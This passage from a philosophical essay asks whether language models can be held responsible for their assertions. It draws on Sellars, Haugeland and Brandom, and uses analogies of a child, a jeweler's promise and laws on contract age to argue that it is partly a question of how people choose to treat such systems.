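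The comparison with the child deserves more weight than this. On Sellars's account, a child's first noises are not yet words in the full sense, though people call them words. She becomes responsible for what she says partly because people treat her as responsible before she is. If positions in a practice depend on other people's attitudes, people could presumably offer one to a machine. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might do so, although he also writes that the asymmetry is not a contingent feature of current technology. The two remarks are consistent if he means that improving the machine would never be enough unless people also treated it differently.

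But people can't make a system responsible merely by treating it as if it were. When children hold dolls to promises, it is a game because nothing they do can make a doll answer for breaking one. On Haugeland's account, the responsible party is whatever learns from the punishment, and with a chatbot it is hard to say what that would be. If a user corrects a false answer, the correction affects the rest of that conversation but not the thousands of others running on the same model at the time. If the company later retrains the model, the change affects future conversations, but the one with the mistake is already over.

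A commitment usually outlasts the conversation in which someone makes it. The jeweler's customer can come back next week with a ring that has turned green, and the jeweler will have to answer for what she told him. A chatbot with no record of last week's conversation can't do that, though it may be able to judge the claim afresh. Some chatbots now store notes from one conversation to the next, so this obstacle may be temporary. If a system with a lasting record couldn't defend what it had told people about metals, they might stop consulting it on the subject. Losing its entitlement to be relied on in this way would be an internal sanction in Brandom's sense, which doesn't have to involve pain.

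The system would also have to hold *us* responsible. If a person challenges a speaker's claims, the speaker owes that person a response, and he can refuse to give one by walking away. Chatbots already point out mistakes, and a user who reads that two of his claims are incompatible does have a problem, but he would have the same problem if he had noticed it himself. Hardly anyone would think he had refused the chatbot anything by closing the window.

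Whether we should come to think that language models can be bound by norms is partly a question about how to treat them. Evidence about what they can do is relevant to that question but does not settle it. Similarly, legislators who set the age at which people can sign contracts have reason to ask how well 16-year-olds understand what they are agreeing to, but even if they knew this in great detail, they would still have to decide whether to hold 16-year-olds to their signatures.
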